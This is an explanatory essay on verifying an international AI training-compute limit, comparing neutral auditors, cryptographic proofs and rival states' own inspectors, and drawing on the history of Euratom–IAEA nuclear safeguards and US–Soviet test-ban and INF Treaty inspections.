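# Mutual inspection by rival states as an alternative to a neutral auditor, from nuclear treaties to AI agreements

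## Three ways to check a rival's promise

In mutual inspection, the parties to an agreement send their own nationals to inspect each other's sites. It is a form of verification, the part of an agreement that lets each party check whether the others are keeping it. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, call this party-on-party inspection and identify it as the most common model in the arms control treaties they examined.

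Instead of inspecting each other, states can use a neutral auditor, such as an international agency, whose findings all sides agree to rely on. If the promise concerns computing, the state under suspicion can also, in principle, supply a cryptographic proof. This is a mathematical demonstration that a claim about data or a computation is true, and a rival can check it without trusting whoever produced it. A single promise about artificial intelligence is enough to compare the three methods.

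### A limit on training

Suppose two states that distrust each other promise not to train an AI model with more than an agreed amount of computation. Training is the calculation that sets a model's weights, its internal numbers, from large quantities of data. Engineers measure its size by counting arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement with this kind of promise as its central term. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group.

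Limits on computation are attractive because computation leaves physical traces. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that advanced models need large installations of hardware, which outsiders can detect and measure far more easily than data or algorithms. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods calls training computation a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do, so a state could keep its promise to limit computation and still build something its rival fears. No method of checking can solve this problem, because the promise limits computation rather than what the model can do.

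As an invented example, if the limit is 10²⁶ operations and one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run at the limit takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days. The state could also divide the run among several buildings. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that dividing a run loses little efficiency, in which case small data centres matter as well as large ones.

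The inspecting state checks the sites of the host state. Under a mutual promise, each state takes both roles. Much of the technical literature calls the host the "prover" and the inspecting state the "verifier".

The inspecting state has to check whether the host accurately described the computing it declared, and whether it left any out, either in a known data centre or in a hidden one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates these two questions. The second is harder to answer because it requires evidence that undeclared computing does not exist.

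Each state can start checking without the other's help by using national technical means, which are its own remote sources, such as satellites and intercepted signals. Satellite images can reveal a large new building and give a rough idea of the hardware inside, but they cannot show what the chips are calculating. Most chips that run a finished model (inference) can also train a new one. Spies or hackers might learn more, but Harack and colleagues doubt that such sources would be reliable over time. A government that catches a violation this way may also keep quiet, because an accusation could expose its source.

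### A neutral auditor

The established example of neutral auditing is nuclear safeguards, which use accounting, measurement and inspection to show whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. It keeps cameras and seals in place between visits.

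An auditor of the training limit could work in a similar way. Both states would declare their data centres, chips and training runs. The auditor's staff would count the chips, read the operating records and draw up a balance. A host with 50,000 chips has 5 million chip-days available in 100 days. If the auditor can account for 4.5 million of them, the missing half million is about a sixth of what a run at the limit would use. A host that hid as much in every period could reach the limit in under 600 days, so the auditor would have to carry the balance over from one period to the next. The auditor would keep the records and give each government only its conclusion.

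The inspecting state must believe that the auditor is both honest and skilled enough to catch a determined cheat. Skill may be harder to find than honesty. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. The host must believe that the auditor will not pass on its secrets.

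In return, the states get a finding that is harder to dismiss as politically motivated. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) accept that a trusted third party would be ideal, but they think it extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers would trust. They therefore propose chips that could act as the third party instead.

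### A cryptographic proof

The most ambitious form of cryptographic proof is a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. In a textbook illustration, a colour-blind checker holds two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him. He hides them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. Someone who sees colour can always tell whether he swapped them, but a bluffer has to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the checker is almost certain that the balls differ, but he still does not know which one is red.

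Modern systems replace the balls with algebra. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties such a proof needs. An honest prover can always produce a proof that passes, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of doing so. The checker learns nothing about the secret beyond the truth of the claim, and checking takes much less work than the original computation. To show that it had kept to the training limit, the host would first issue a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes its data, code and weights without disclosing them. It would then prove that a run of a stated number of steps turned those inputs into the finished model. The checker could calculate the number of operations from the number of steps and the size of the model.

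The immediate obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, attributes this to training being long, often randomised and far more complex than producing one answer from a finished model. Liang and colleagues consider a step-by-step proof for a large language model impractical with current techniques. They cite an earlier system, Kaizen, which needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network tiny by present standards. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years.

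Their own method does not check the training run. The developer commits to a finished model, and the auditor then picks test texts that the developer could not have prepared for. The developer proves how well the model scores on them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. This is real progress, but on a different problem, because the score measures only how well a model predicts text. Two models with the same score may have taken very different amounts of computation to train.

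Faster proofs would still cover only the inputs the host declared and committed to. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the developer does not forge the committed dataset, as does earlier work on proofs of training. In the present example, the host could cheat more simply by training a second model on chips it never declared. It would not need to forge anything, because nobody would ask for a proof of that training.

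Closing that gap requires equipment in the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures all traffic in and out of a data centre and stores a time-stamped fingerprint of it, which the host can later match to its declared work. Someone must also check that no cable bypasses the device. Harack and colleagues note that a person can check some cryptographic proofs while trusting only his own computer. That is true of the mathematical statement, but if the statement is meant to describe everything a building full of chips did, he has to trust the hardware too.

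### The rival's own inspectors

In the third arrangement, the inspecting state sends its own people. They check the machines on site against the declared inventory, trace the connections between them, and return at intervals or on demand. Harack and colleagues think such visits are feasible for an initial hardware check, for repeat checks after maintenance or a challenge, and for random sampling. They rule out frequent inspection of every AI chip because millions are already in use.

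Visual inspections also expose fairly few secrets. An inspector relying on his own senses would learn the building's layout, inventory and wiring, which is what he came to see. A rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so walking through the hall shows how much computing the host could do but not what it did. To learn that, inspectors need operating records, power readings or their own instruments, each of which brings them closer to the host's secrets. Some nuclear instruments reduce this conflict by displaying only an agreed yes or no.

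In mutual inspection, the inspecting state relies on its own people rather than a third party. It also depends on the access they get, and a host that controls where they can go can make that access of very little use.

| Way of checking | What the inspecting state must trust | What the host must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral auditor | The auditor's honesty and competence | The auditor's discretion |
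| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics, the hardware and the declared inputs | That the proof leaks nothing beyond the claim |
| Own inspectors | Its own people and the access they are given | That the limits on access protect its secrets |

### One alarm or a joint finding

Teams from different states might share the inspection of a site, so that nobody has to rely on one team alone. This is called distributed trust, which can mean either that any one team may raise an alarm by itself or that a finding stands only if all the teams agree.

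A calculation with two hypothetical teams shows the difference. The teams work independently, and each has a 60% chance of detecting a violation and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when there is none.

If either team can raise the alarm alone, a violation goes undetected only when both miss it. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so detection rises to 84%. False alarms also rise, to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If both teams must agree, detection falls to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and false alarms fall to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

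How much a government should trust an alarm also depends on how common violations are. The last column below assumes that one in ten inspected sites hides a violation.

| Rule | Violations detected | False alarms at clean sites | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team alone | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| Either team may raise the alarm | 84% | 9.75% | 49% |
| Both teams must agree | 36% | 0.25% | 94% |

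A state that most fears a secret training run will want the either-team rule and must accept that about half of its alarms will be false. Joint findings will appeal more to a state that fears a false accusation, although they miss nearly two in three violations. They also give every participant a veto. Harack and colleagues make the same point about schemes in which several states hold the keys that license AI chips, since any holder can block the licence if every key is necessary.

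All of this depends on the checks being independent. Harack and colleagues set the same condition when they multiply the chances of evading two separate checks, so that a 20% chance and a 5% chance give a 1% chance of evading both. Two teams that follow the same escort through the building and read the same falsified log will tend to miss the same things. If they always miss the same things, adding the second team leaves the chance of detection at 60%.

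With rival states, the condition fails more simply because one team may not want to find a violation. Suppose one team at a data centre comes from the host state and the other from its rival. If the host's government is cheating, its own team does not want to find the violation and may have orders not to. The either-team rule then gives 60% detection, all from the rival's team, and the both-teams rule gives zero. The rival's team also has its own interests. The 5% in the example covers only honest mistakes, not accusations made in bad faith or visits requested in order to look at something else. Mutual inspection therefore provides one motivated check at each state's sites, rather than two independent ones.

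Rival inspectors working on those terms could replace the neutral auditor only if governments other than their own gave weight to their findings, despite knowing which answer the inspectors hoped for. To replace the cryptographic proof as well, they would have to establish what the host's chips computed without taking its models and data home.

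## Euratom and the IAEA: two inspectorates over the same material, 1957 to today

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, inspects the civil nuclear material of its member states. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded it by treaty in March 1957, twelve years after the Second World War, in which Germany had occupied most of the others. All six accepted inspection by a body with authority over them. In the 1960s they had to argue with the Soviet Union, and with their ally the United States, over whether outsiders should rely on its results.

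### Inspectors who answer to the Community

Inspection was only one part of Euratom's programme (Ozga 2001). Chapter 7 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) sets out the rules for it. The operator of a plant must describe its basic technical features to the Commission, the Community's executive, and keep records that account for its nuclear material. The Commission recruits the inspectors, who report any infringement to it. It consults a government before an inspector's first assignment in that country, and this consultation covers all the inspector's later visits. Inspectors then have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. National officials may accompany them if their government asks, but may not delay them.

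If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission applies to the President of the European Court of Justice for an order to enforce it, and the President must decide within three days. In an urgent case the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. A company that breaks the rules faces penalties ranging from a warning to the loss of its nuclear material. The Commission and the national government can also agree to put the company under outside administration for up to four months.

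This differs from mutual inspection in the strict sense. If France and Germany inspected each other under a bilateral treaty, a French inspector at a German plant would report to the French government, whereas a French inspector working for Euratom reports to an institution that both countries share. Euratom's members also gave up more control than states normally do in arms control. Under an arms control treaty, a government can turn inspectors away and accept the diplomatic consequences, but a Euratom member that does so faces a court order.

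The inspectors, however, check only that nobody diverts material from the use its owner has declared. Material being processed for defence purposes is exempt, so a member could build nuclear weapons without breaking these rules, as France did.

### The self-inspection objection

Euratom's standing became an international problem when governments began to negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. That promise had to be checked, and the first American draft of the treaty, in August 1965, referred to safeguards by the IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards", which would have let Euratom do the checking alone.

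The Soviet delegation called this self-monitoring, according to *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999), a history by one of the delegation's members. In November 1966 the delegation proposed that every non-nuclear party accept IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear work. But the Soviet government was already warning in 1956 and 1957, before Euratom had inspected anything, that West Germany would use the organisation to make atomic weapons, so the Soviet objection is poor evidence that Euratom's inspectors did their job badly.

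Secretary of State Dean Rusk said in a television interview that he had no doubts about Euratom's safeguards, but that the difficulty was convincing 120 other countries. He expected other regions to form small groups of nations that would inspect themselves and keep outsiders away. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House aide, named some of these hypothetical inspectorates, including "Sovatom" and "Arabatom". If Washington asked the world to trust an inspectorate run by its allies, it would have little reason to reject one run by Moscow's allies. Japan, an American ally outside Euratom, also objected to self-monitoring, so the complaint is harder to dismiss as Soviet propaganda.

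Euratom's members had their own reasons for refusing a second inspectorate. Bunn, who negotiated for the United States, writes in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006) that West Germany and Italy disliked the prospect of IAEA inspectors who might be Soviet nationals, and also had doubts about giving up the right to nuclear weapons for good. Other members feared industrial espionage. The proposed duties were also one-sided, since the nuclear powers would be exempt and the Soviet Union refused inspection even of its civil plants. According to an IAEA account of the period, Euratom's non-nuclear members, with the Commission's support, demanded equal status for the Community's safeguards.

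An American draft of March 1967 gave Euratom and the IAEA three years to agree on how the IAEA would verify Euratom's system. If they failed, IAEA safeguards would apply. The West German coalition government rejected the draft, although its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, found it acceptable.

The deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency suggested the idea that eventually worked, which was for Euratom's inspectors to act like a company's own bookkeepers and for the IAEA to check their work periodically, as an outside accountant would. Euratom's members could not agree on this either when the Americans first proposed it. During an outing in the mountains above Lake Geneva, Timerbaev then proposed that states might conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states". This wording would let Euratom's members negotiate as a group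 without the treaty having to mention Euratom.

Neither the American nor the Soviet delegation had permission to depart from its instructions. Bunn recalls that each therefore reported the joint text to its own government as the other side's draft. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* fits his account, since it describes a "Soviet draft" that the head of the Soviet delegation had not yet discussed with Moscow. The two governments presented an agreed article to the Geneva disarmament conference in January 1968.

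That article settled who would sign an agreement with the IAEA but not what the IAEA would be allowed to do. Euratom's non-nuclear members signed the NPT but delayed ratifying it until they had negotiated inspection standards they could accept. Bunn thinks this gave them enough leverage to protect Euratom's position.

### The division of labour in the 1973 agreement

Seven non-nuclear states, Euratom and the IAEA signed their agreement in Brussels on 5 April 1973. The IAEA circulated it as document INFCIRC/193, *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany* and others (1973). NTI, an American non-profit organisation, lists this agreement alongside the separate ones that Britain and France have as nuclear-armed states.

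Under the 1973 agreement, Euratom runs the basic system of accounts and inspections. The IAEA verifies Euratom's findings, and its verification must include independent measurements and observations. A protocol to the agreement limits this independent work in practice. IAEA inspectors attend some of Euratom's inspections and, wherever that is enough for their purposes, work by watching Euratom's inspectors. They can do more only where the detailed arrangements for a plant provide for it or where an unforeseen problem makes it essential and urgent.

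Both sides tried to limit the number of visits. The agreement sets a ceiling on routine IAEA inspection in man-days. A man-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours. For a reactor, the ceiling is one sixth of a 300-day man-year, or 50 man-days. For a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel, it is 100 man-days plus 0.4 × E, where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms". This unit gives more weight to material closer to weapons grade. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A hypothetical plant that processes 500 tonnes a year at 4% enrichment would have an E of 500,000 × 0.04², or 800, and a ceiling of 420 man-days.

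The actual number of IAEA visits also depends on how well Euratom performs. The criteria include how independent Euratom's safeguards are from the plant operators, how promptly it reports, and how consistent its reports are with the IAEA's own verification. The IAEA can inspect less if its own checks show that Euratom is reliable.

One clause addresses the fear of Soviet inspectors by requiring the IAEA to tell the Community and the states the nationality of each proposed inspector and to get their consent before appointing him. Since a government could use the right to refuse inspectors to obstruct inspection altogether, repeated refusals go to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

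The IAEA reaches its own conclusion, which Euratom cannot veto, although Euratom can contest how the IAEA carries out an inspection. If the IAEA's Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no diversion has occurred, the Board may report the matter, even without proof that anything is missing. Under the agreement, most disputes that the parties cannot settle go to arbitration, but disputes over such a finding are excluded.

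### A joint inspection, step by step

Inspectors start with the accounts. A plant consists of one or more material balance areas, zones in which inspectors can measure everything that enters, leaves and stays. The operator reports to Euratom, which keeps central accounts and sends the changes to the IAEA every month. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 40 tonnes of uranium, receives 300 and ships 295. If its books show the expected 45 tonnes but a physical count finds 44.97, the missing 30 kilograms are "material unaccounted for". Whether they matter depends on the accuracy of the measurements. Where errors of that size are normal, the difference may mean nothing, but if a plant can usually account for its uranium to within two or three kilograms, the operator needs to explain it.

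Before the count, Euratom sends the IAEA a list of the numbers, types and contents of the items it plans to inspect. The IAEA uses the list to decide whether to attend. The two bodies agree in advance on how to select items at random. They also agree beforehand on how to check the reference standards against which they calibrate instruments, because an inspector would learn nothing useful from watching a measurement on a badly calibrated scale.

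At the plant, the inspectors compare the operator's records with the reports, count the items and measure some of them. They take samples for both inspectorates from the same randomly selected batches, usually at the same time. If the laboratories' results for a batch differ, the cause is more likely to be the analysis, or interference with a sample, than variation in the uranium. The IAEA may also bring its own measuring equipment.

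Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, so inspectors do not have to remeasure its contents at each visit. A camera records movements in a storage hall. Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers after inspections that IAEA staff attended, and sends it reports on its other inspections under the agreement. The IAEA then states, for each material balance area, how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is.

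### Ending the double work

The agreement required both bodies to avoid unnecessary duplication, but the arrangements they built on it caused a good deal of duplication. When one inspector measured and a second watched, the job took two people. At some plants the two bodies formed joint teams instead, which also needed many inspectors.

By 1990 the IAEA was spending about 3,000 man-days a year on inspections under the agreement, about half of them at three fuel plants, according to *Safeguards in the European Union*, by the IAEA officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo. The IAEA also took more than 300 samples that year. The two officials assumed that Euratom took at least as many, for analysis in separate laboratories, and considered about half of the combined total necessary. Each body was also developing its own video surveillance system.

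On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the responsible European commissioner, signed the New Partnership Approach to end this duplication. Under its central rule, "one job, one person", an inspector from either body would carry out a task for both, and quality control would let each body reach its own conclusion.

| Task | Earlier working arrangements | New Partnership Approach |
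|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Euratom measures while the IAEA watches, or a joint team does the work | One inspector does each job for both bodies |
| Samples | Each body uses its own laboratories | The two share laboratories and take fewer samples |
| Cameras | Each body develops its own system | The two agree on common equipment |
| Conclusion | The IAEA reaches its own | The IAEA reaches its own |

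The two sides had to settle how much the IAEA could leave to Euratom. Blix told his Board in June 1992 that member states would accept a genuine partnership but not the IAEA delegating its tasks to Euratom, and he insisted that the IAEA have access to all necessary information. If the IAEA had simply endorsed Euratom's measurements, the Soviet objection of 1966 to self-inspection would have applied again. The details were still under negotiation in November 1993, when a British minister looked forward to the end of the talks (Hansard, 1993).

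At power reactors that used ordinary uranium fuel, the new scheme called for one full physical inventory a year and three shorter inspections in between, plus checks on shipments of spent fuel. A single inspector from either body could carry out each shorter inspection. At one German fuel plant, the IAEA's effort fell from 450 man-days a year to 65. Across all the plants under the agreement, it fell from about 3,000 to about 1,200, partly because two large facilities had closed. The two officials thought that other regions could adopt parts of the scheme if they had the technical capacity. Argentina and Brazil had by then signed a four-party agreement that placed the IAEA alongside ABACC, their joint inspectorate.

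Both inspectorates still operate. The IAEA (2025) reports more than 3,000 inspections in 2024. That total covers 190 states and counts inspections rather than man-days, so it is not comparable with the European figures from the 1990s.

Euratom has also renewed its rules for operators. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) has applied since July 2025 and replaces a regulation from 2005. A 2022 evaluation had found that the old rules worked but were becoming less effective, mainly because technology and the nuclear industry had changed (European Commission, 2025). Twelve of the old regulation's annexes remain in use until October 2028, according to *Accession to the European Union treaty*, a list of legislation from Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI.

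### What the second inspectorate added

Euratom's members trusted its inspectors enough to want no others. States outside the group would not accept that arrangement, and the NPT negotiators agreed on a text only when they gave the IAEA the right to check Euratom's work. American officials pressed for this even though they thought well of its inspections, so better inspection by Euratom alone would probably not have solved the problem. When two rivals inspect each other, each has the other's inspectors on its own territory. They would face Euratom's difficulty only if they wanted third countries to believe them, and the suspicion then would be that the two had colluded.

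This outside check seems to require few staff. Under the agreement's definition of a man-year, 3,000 man-days is the work of ten inspectors, not counting travel, laboratories and office staff. But the IAEA could use those inspectors elsewhere. Thorstensen and Chitumbo report that it used the savings partly for inspections in the new states of the former Soviet Union, where the need was arguably greater than at a German fuel plant that Euratom already inspected.

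Most of the duplicated work was also unnecessary for an independent check. Suppose Euratom's inspector measures 100 containers and five of his results are false. An IAEA inspector who remeasures 20 containers chosen at random has a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. If he remeasures 45, the chance is 95%, with less than half the work of remeasuring all 100. These odds hold only if nobody can predict which containers he will choose and his instrument reads accurately.

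Shared equipment puts the second condition at risk, since anyone who doctored one camera would deceive both inspectorates. Under the New Partnership Approach, Euratom's staff could install and remove sealed cameras on behalf of both bodies, and the two reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg. Devices on the cameras recorded where they were installed or removed, so that the IAEA could confirm their location without being there. In 1995 engineers were still working on a way to reveal tampering with one of the systems.

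## US and Soviet inspectors at each other's missile sites, 1963 to 2001

The United States and the Soviet Union had no common institution like Euratom that could inspect them both, so if they wanted inspections, they would have to let each other in. They tried to agree on mutual inspections in talks about a nuclear test ban and failed in 1963. They accepted a far more intrusive system in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and ran it for thirteen years.

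### Three inspections or seven

By the early 1960s seismographs could detect an underground nuclear explosion from abroad but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so the American government wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1960 it suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviet government offered three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 the Soviet government withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

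Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, revived the offer of two or three inspections in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis. He thought an American negotiator had told a Soviet minister that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the negotiator had mentioned only eight to ten, already a reduction from twelve to twenty. In February 1963 the Americans came down to seven. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev in a joint letter that the difference between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve" (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

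A quota of seven inspections would have offered much better protection than three against a series of secret tests, though either would probably have missed a single test. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union and thought that other information might explain as many as half of them, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Suppose 25 remained and one was a secret test. Inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 28% chance of reaching it with seven visits and a 12% chance with three. If five of the 25 were tests, seven visits would reach at least one of them 84% of the time, and three visits 50%. In practice, inspectors would start with the most suspicious cases and do better than this, provided they recognised a test site when they reached it.

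In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, Daley (2026) argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not results from seismology. A Romanian delegate made a harsher version of this argument at the time, quoting American senators and officials who had admitted that their government's earlier demands relied on earthquake records from the 1930s and contained a "monumental error". The American delegate answered that his government had used the best data it had.

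He also explained how what he called "reciprocal or adversary inspection" would work, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1963). Each nuclear side would choose which tremors to inspect on the other's territory and lead the team. A team of twenty would include fourteen technical experts from the inspecting side and six people from countries outside both military alliances. The host could send an observer for every inspector. The inspection area would be an ellipse of at most 500 square kilometres, and the host could exclude a sensitive defence installation if it explained why.

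*Todis 806 to Geneva, February 18*, the U.S. State Department's instructions to the American negotiators, gave an inspection team six weeks to search on the ground and from low-flying helicopters, with more time if it needed to drill. Seven inspections would have covered at most 3,500 square kilometres, less than 0.02% of Soviet territory. The Soviet delegation did not respond to these arrangements. It wanted to settle the number of inspections first, but the Americans thought both sides had to know what an inspection would involve before they could do so.

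### Why Moscow called it espionage

Khrushchev had explained his objection to the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, in July 1962. He kept bringing up the U-2, the American spy plane that Soviet forces had shot down two years earlier, and complained that the American military always wanted more information. He said the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases, so the Americans could easily arrange to inspect them all. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the conversation, Thompson concluded that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that Washington wanted to locate his missiles, but probably cared even more about hiding his relative weakness.

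If Thompson was right, honest inspectors would have done as much damage as spies. If a government has fewer missiles than its rival believes, it is worse off as soon as the rival learns the true number. Kennedy had offered to accept any reasonable security measures during the inspectors' journey, as long as they could confirm that they had reached the right place. Those measures would have limited what the inspectors saw on the way, but could not have removed Khrushchev's suspicion about why they were coming.

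On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer altogether. Harriman, the American envoy, reports in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared the Americans to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, Khrushchev replied that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

He was willing to allow some kinds of inspection. At the same meeting he offered to exchange inspectors who could give warning of a surprise attack from railway junctions, ports, airfields and main roads, but not at missile bases. He also still accepted automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. But he would not let American teams search the country, and the American government would not sign a full test ban without them. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water,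 but not underground tests, the only kind for which Washington had demanded inspectors.

### What had changed by 1987

By the 1980s satellites regularly photographed missile bases on both sides, so the locations Khrushchev had tried to protect were no longer much of a secret. The Soviet Union also had less weakness to hide, since it had more than twice as many missiles covered by the INF Treaty as the United States did. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, was willing to let inspectors in. In September 1986 his government signed the Stockholm Document, which let 35 states send four-person inspection teams to one another's large military exercises and barred the host from refusing.

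*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency, counts only five such inspections in 1987. In the first full year of the INF Treaty, the two governments had the right to make more than 340.

The INF Treaty was also easier to inspect than a limit on numbers would have been, because it banned all ground-launched missiles, ballistic and cruise, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. After the deadline for destroying them, even one such missile was a violation, so inspectors did not have to check a total against a limit.

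The teams came entirely from the two rivals, without the neutral members the Americans had proposed in 1963. This is normal for treaties between two states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that 95% of the bilateral treaties in their dataset use the parties' own inspectors.

### From the first count to the last missile

Each government first listed its missiles, launchers and related equipment, along with their locations, in a memorandum attached to the treaty. It then updated the list regularly, and inspectors checked whether the list was accurate.

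| Inspection | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July and August 1988 | To compare the declared numbers with what was at the sites |
| Elimination | As each side destroyed its missiles, until mid-1991 | To watch the destruction |
| Close-out | After a site had given up its missile work | To confirm that the work had stopped |
| Short-notice | Every year until 2001 | To check that missiles had not returned to current or former sites |

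For the baseline inspections, American teams had 60 days to visit the 130 sites open to them in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, or more than two a day. Soviet teams had 31 sites to visit in the United States and five Western European countries.

Negotiators had failed to agree on a quota for inspections in 1963. The later quota for short-notice inspections allowed each side 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185. This quota covered all the countries where the other side had based its missiles, so the Belgian government told parliament in a Chamber of Representatives document that it could not estimate how many Soviet teams would visit the American installations in Belgium.

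Inspectors could visit only places specified under the treaty. If a government had hidden missiles in a forest or an unlisted warehouse, the other side would have had to find them with satellites or spies.

### One team's journey

The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reproduces the treaty and its Protocol on Inspections, which contains the rules. One day after the treaty came into force, each side had to hand over three lists of proposed personnel, one for aircrew, one for travelling inspectors and one for inspectors who would live at a factory. Each list could have no more than 200 names. The other side had 20 days to object, and anyone it rejected could not serve.

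Inspectors had much the same protection as diplomats. The host could not arrest them or search their papers or living quarters. If it decided that an inspector had broken the rules, it could demand his removal from the list of inspectors, and his own government had to bring him home at once. The INF Treaty, unlike the agreement between Euratom and the IAEA, had no outside body to deal with repeated refusals. A government that thought its rival was rejecting inspectors unfairly could only raise the matter with the rival or reject some of the rival's inspectors in return.

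The Defense Department set up the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988. American inspectors assigned to a short-notice inspection in the western Soviet Union usually met in Washington and flew to Frankfurt, where the agency had a field office. There they formed a team of up to ten, collected their equipment and received final instructions. Many of the agency's team leaders had studied Russian and Soviet affairs, and some inspectors had served in the American missile units that the treaty was about to abolish.

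The American government had to announce the visit at least 16 hours before the team landed. The notice gave the arrival time and the point of entry, which for this part of the country was Moscow, but not the site to be inspected. An American embassy official and Soviet escorts met the aircraft. The escorts could examine the team's equipment, which might include measuring tapes, portable scales, cameras and radiation detectors.

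Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team leader named the site. The Soviet side then had an hour to stop removing missiles, launchers and other equipment covered by the treaty from the site, and nine hours to deliver the team there. Soviet officials knew for most of a day that inspectors were coming, but had an hour at most to clear the right place. To be sure of clearing it in time, they would have had to clear every site the team might choose. The point of entry narrowed the choice a little, because teams bound for the eastern Soviet Union came in through Siberia.

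After a short briefing from their escorts at the site, the inspectors had 24 hours to inspect it, or up to 32 if the escorts agreed. They could look inside buildings, vehicles and containers large enough to hold something the treaty covered. Smaller spaces were off limits, which kept much of the base's other work private without leaving room to hide a missile.

The team leader wrote a factual report within two hours of finishing the inspection. He and a Soviet escort signed it, and each side kept a copy. This gave the two governments an agreed record of what the inspectors had counted and measured, even if they later argued about what it meant. Harahan's cover photograph shows an American naval captain and a Soviet colonel in May 1991, signing the report on the last SS-20 missile.

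American officials also worried about the Soviet officers they had to receive at their own bases. One of the new agency's first three deputy directors was a counterintelligence official chosen by the head of the FBI.

### Living at the factory gate

Inspectors could confirm that no banned missiles were at the listed bases, but a factory could make new ones between visits. The treaty therefore allowed portal monitoring, in which foreign inspectors were stationed at a plant's exits. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other's country, day and night, for up to 13 years.

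The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. Its factory had assembled the SS-20, the most important of the Soviet missiles banned by the INF Treaty, and still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of Harahan's history, explains why the two were hard to tell apart. Their first stages looked alike, and their canisters and railcars were similar in size and weight. The clearest difference was inside the sealed canister, which reached the inspectors at the gate in a closed railcar. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage measured 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25, so the inspectors had to find a difference of 20 centimetres.

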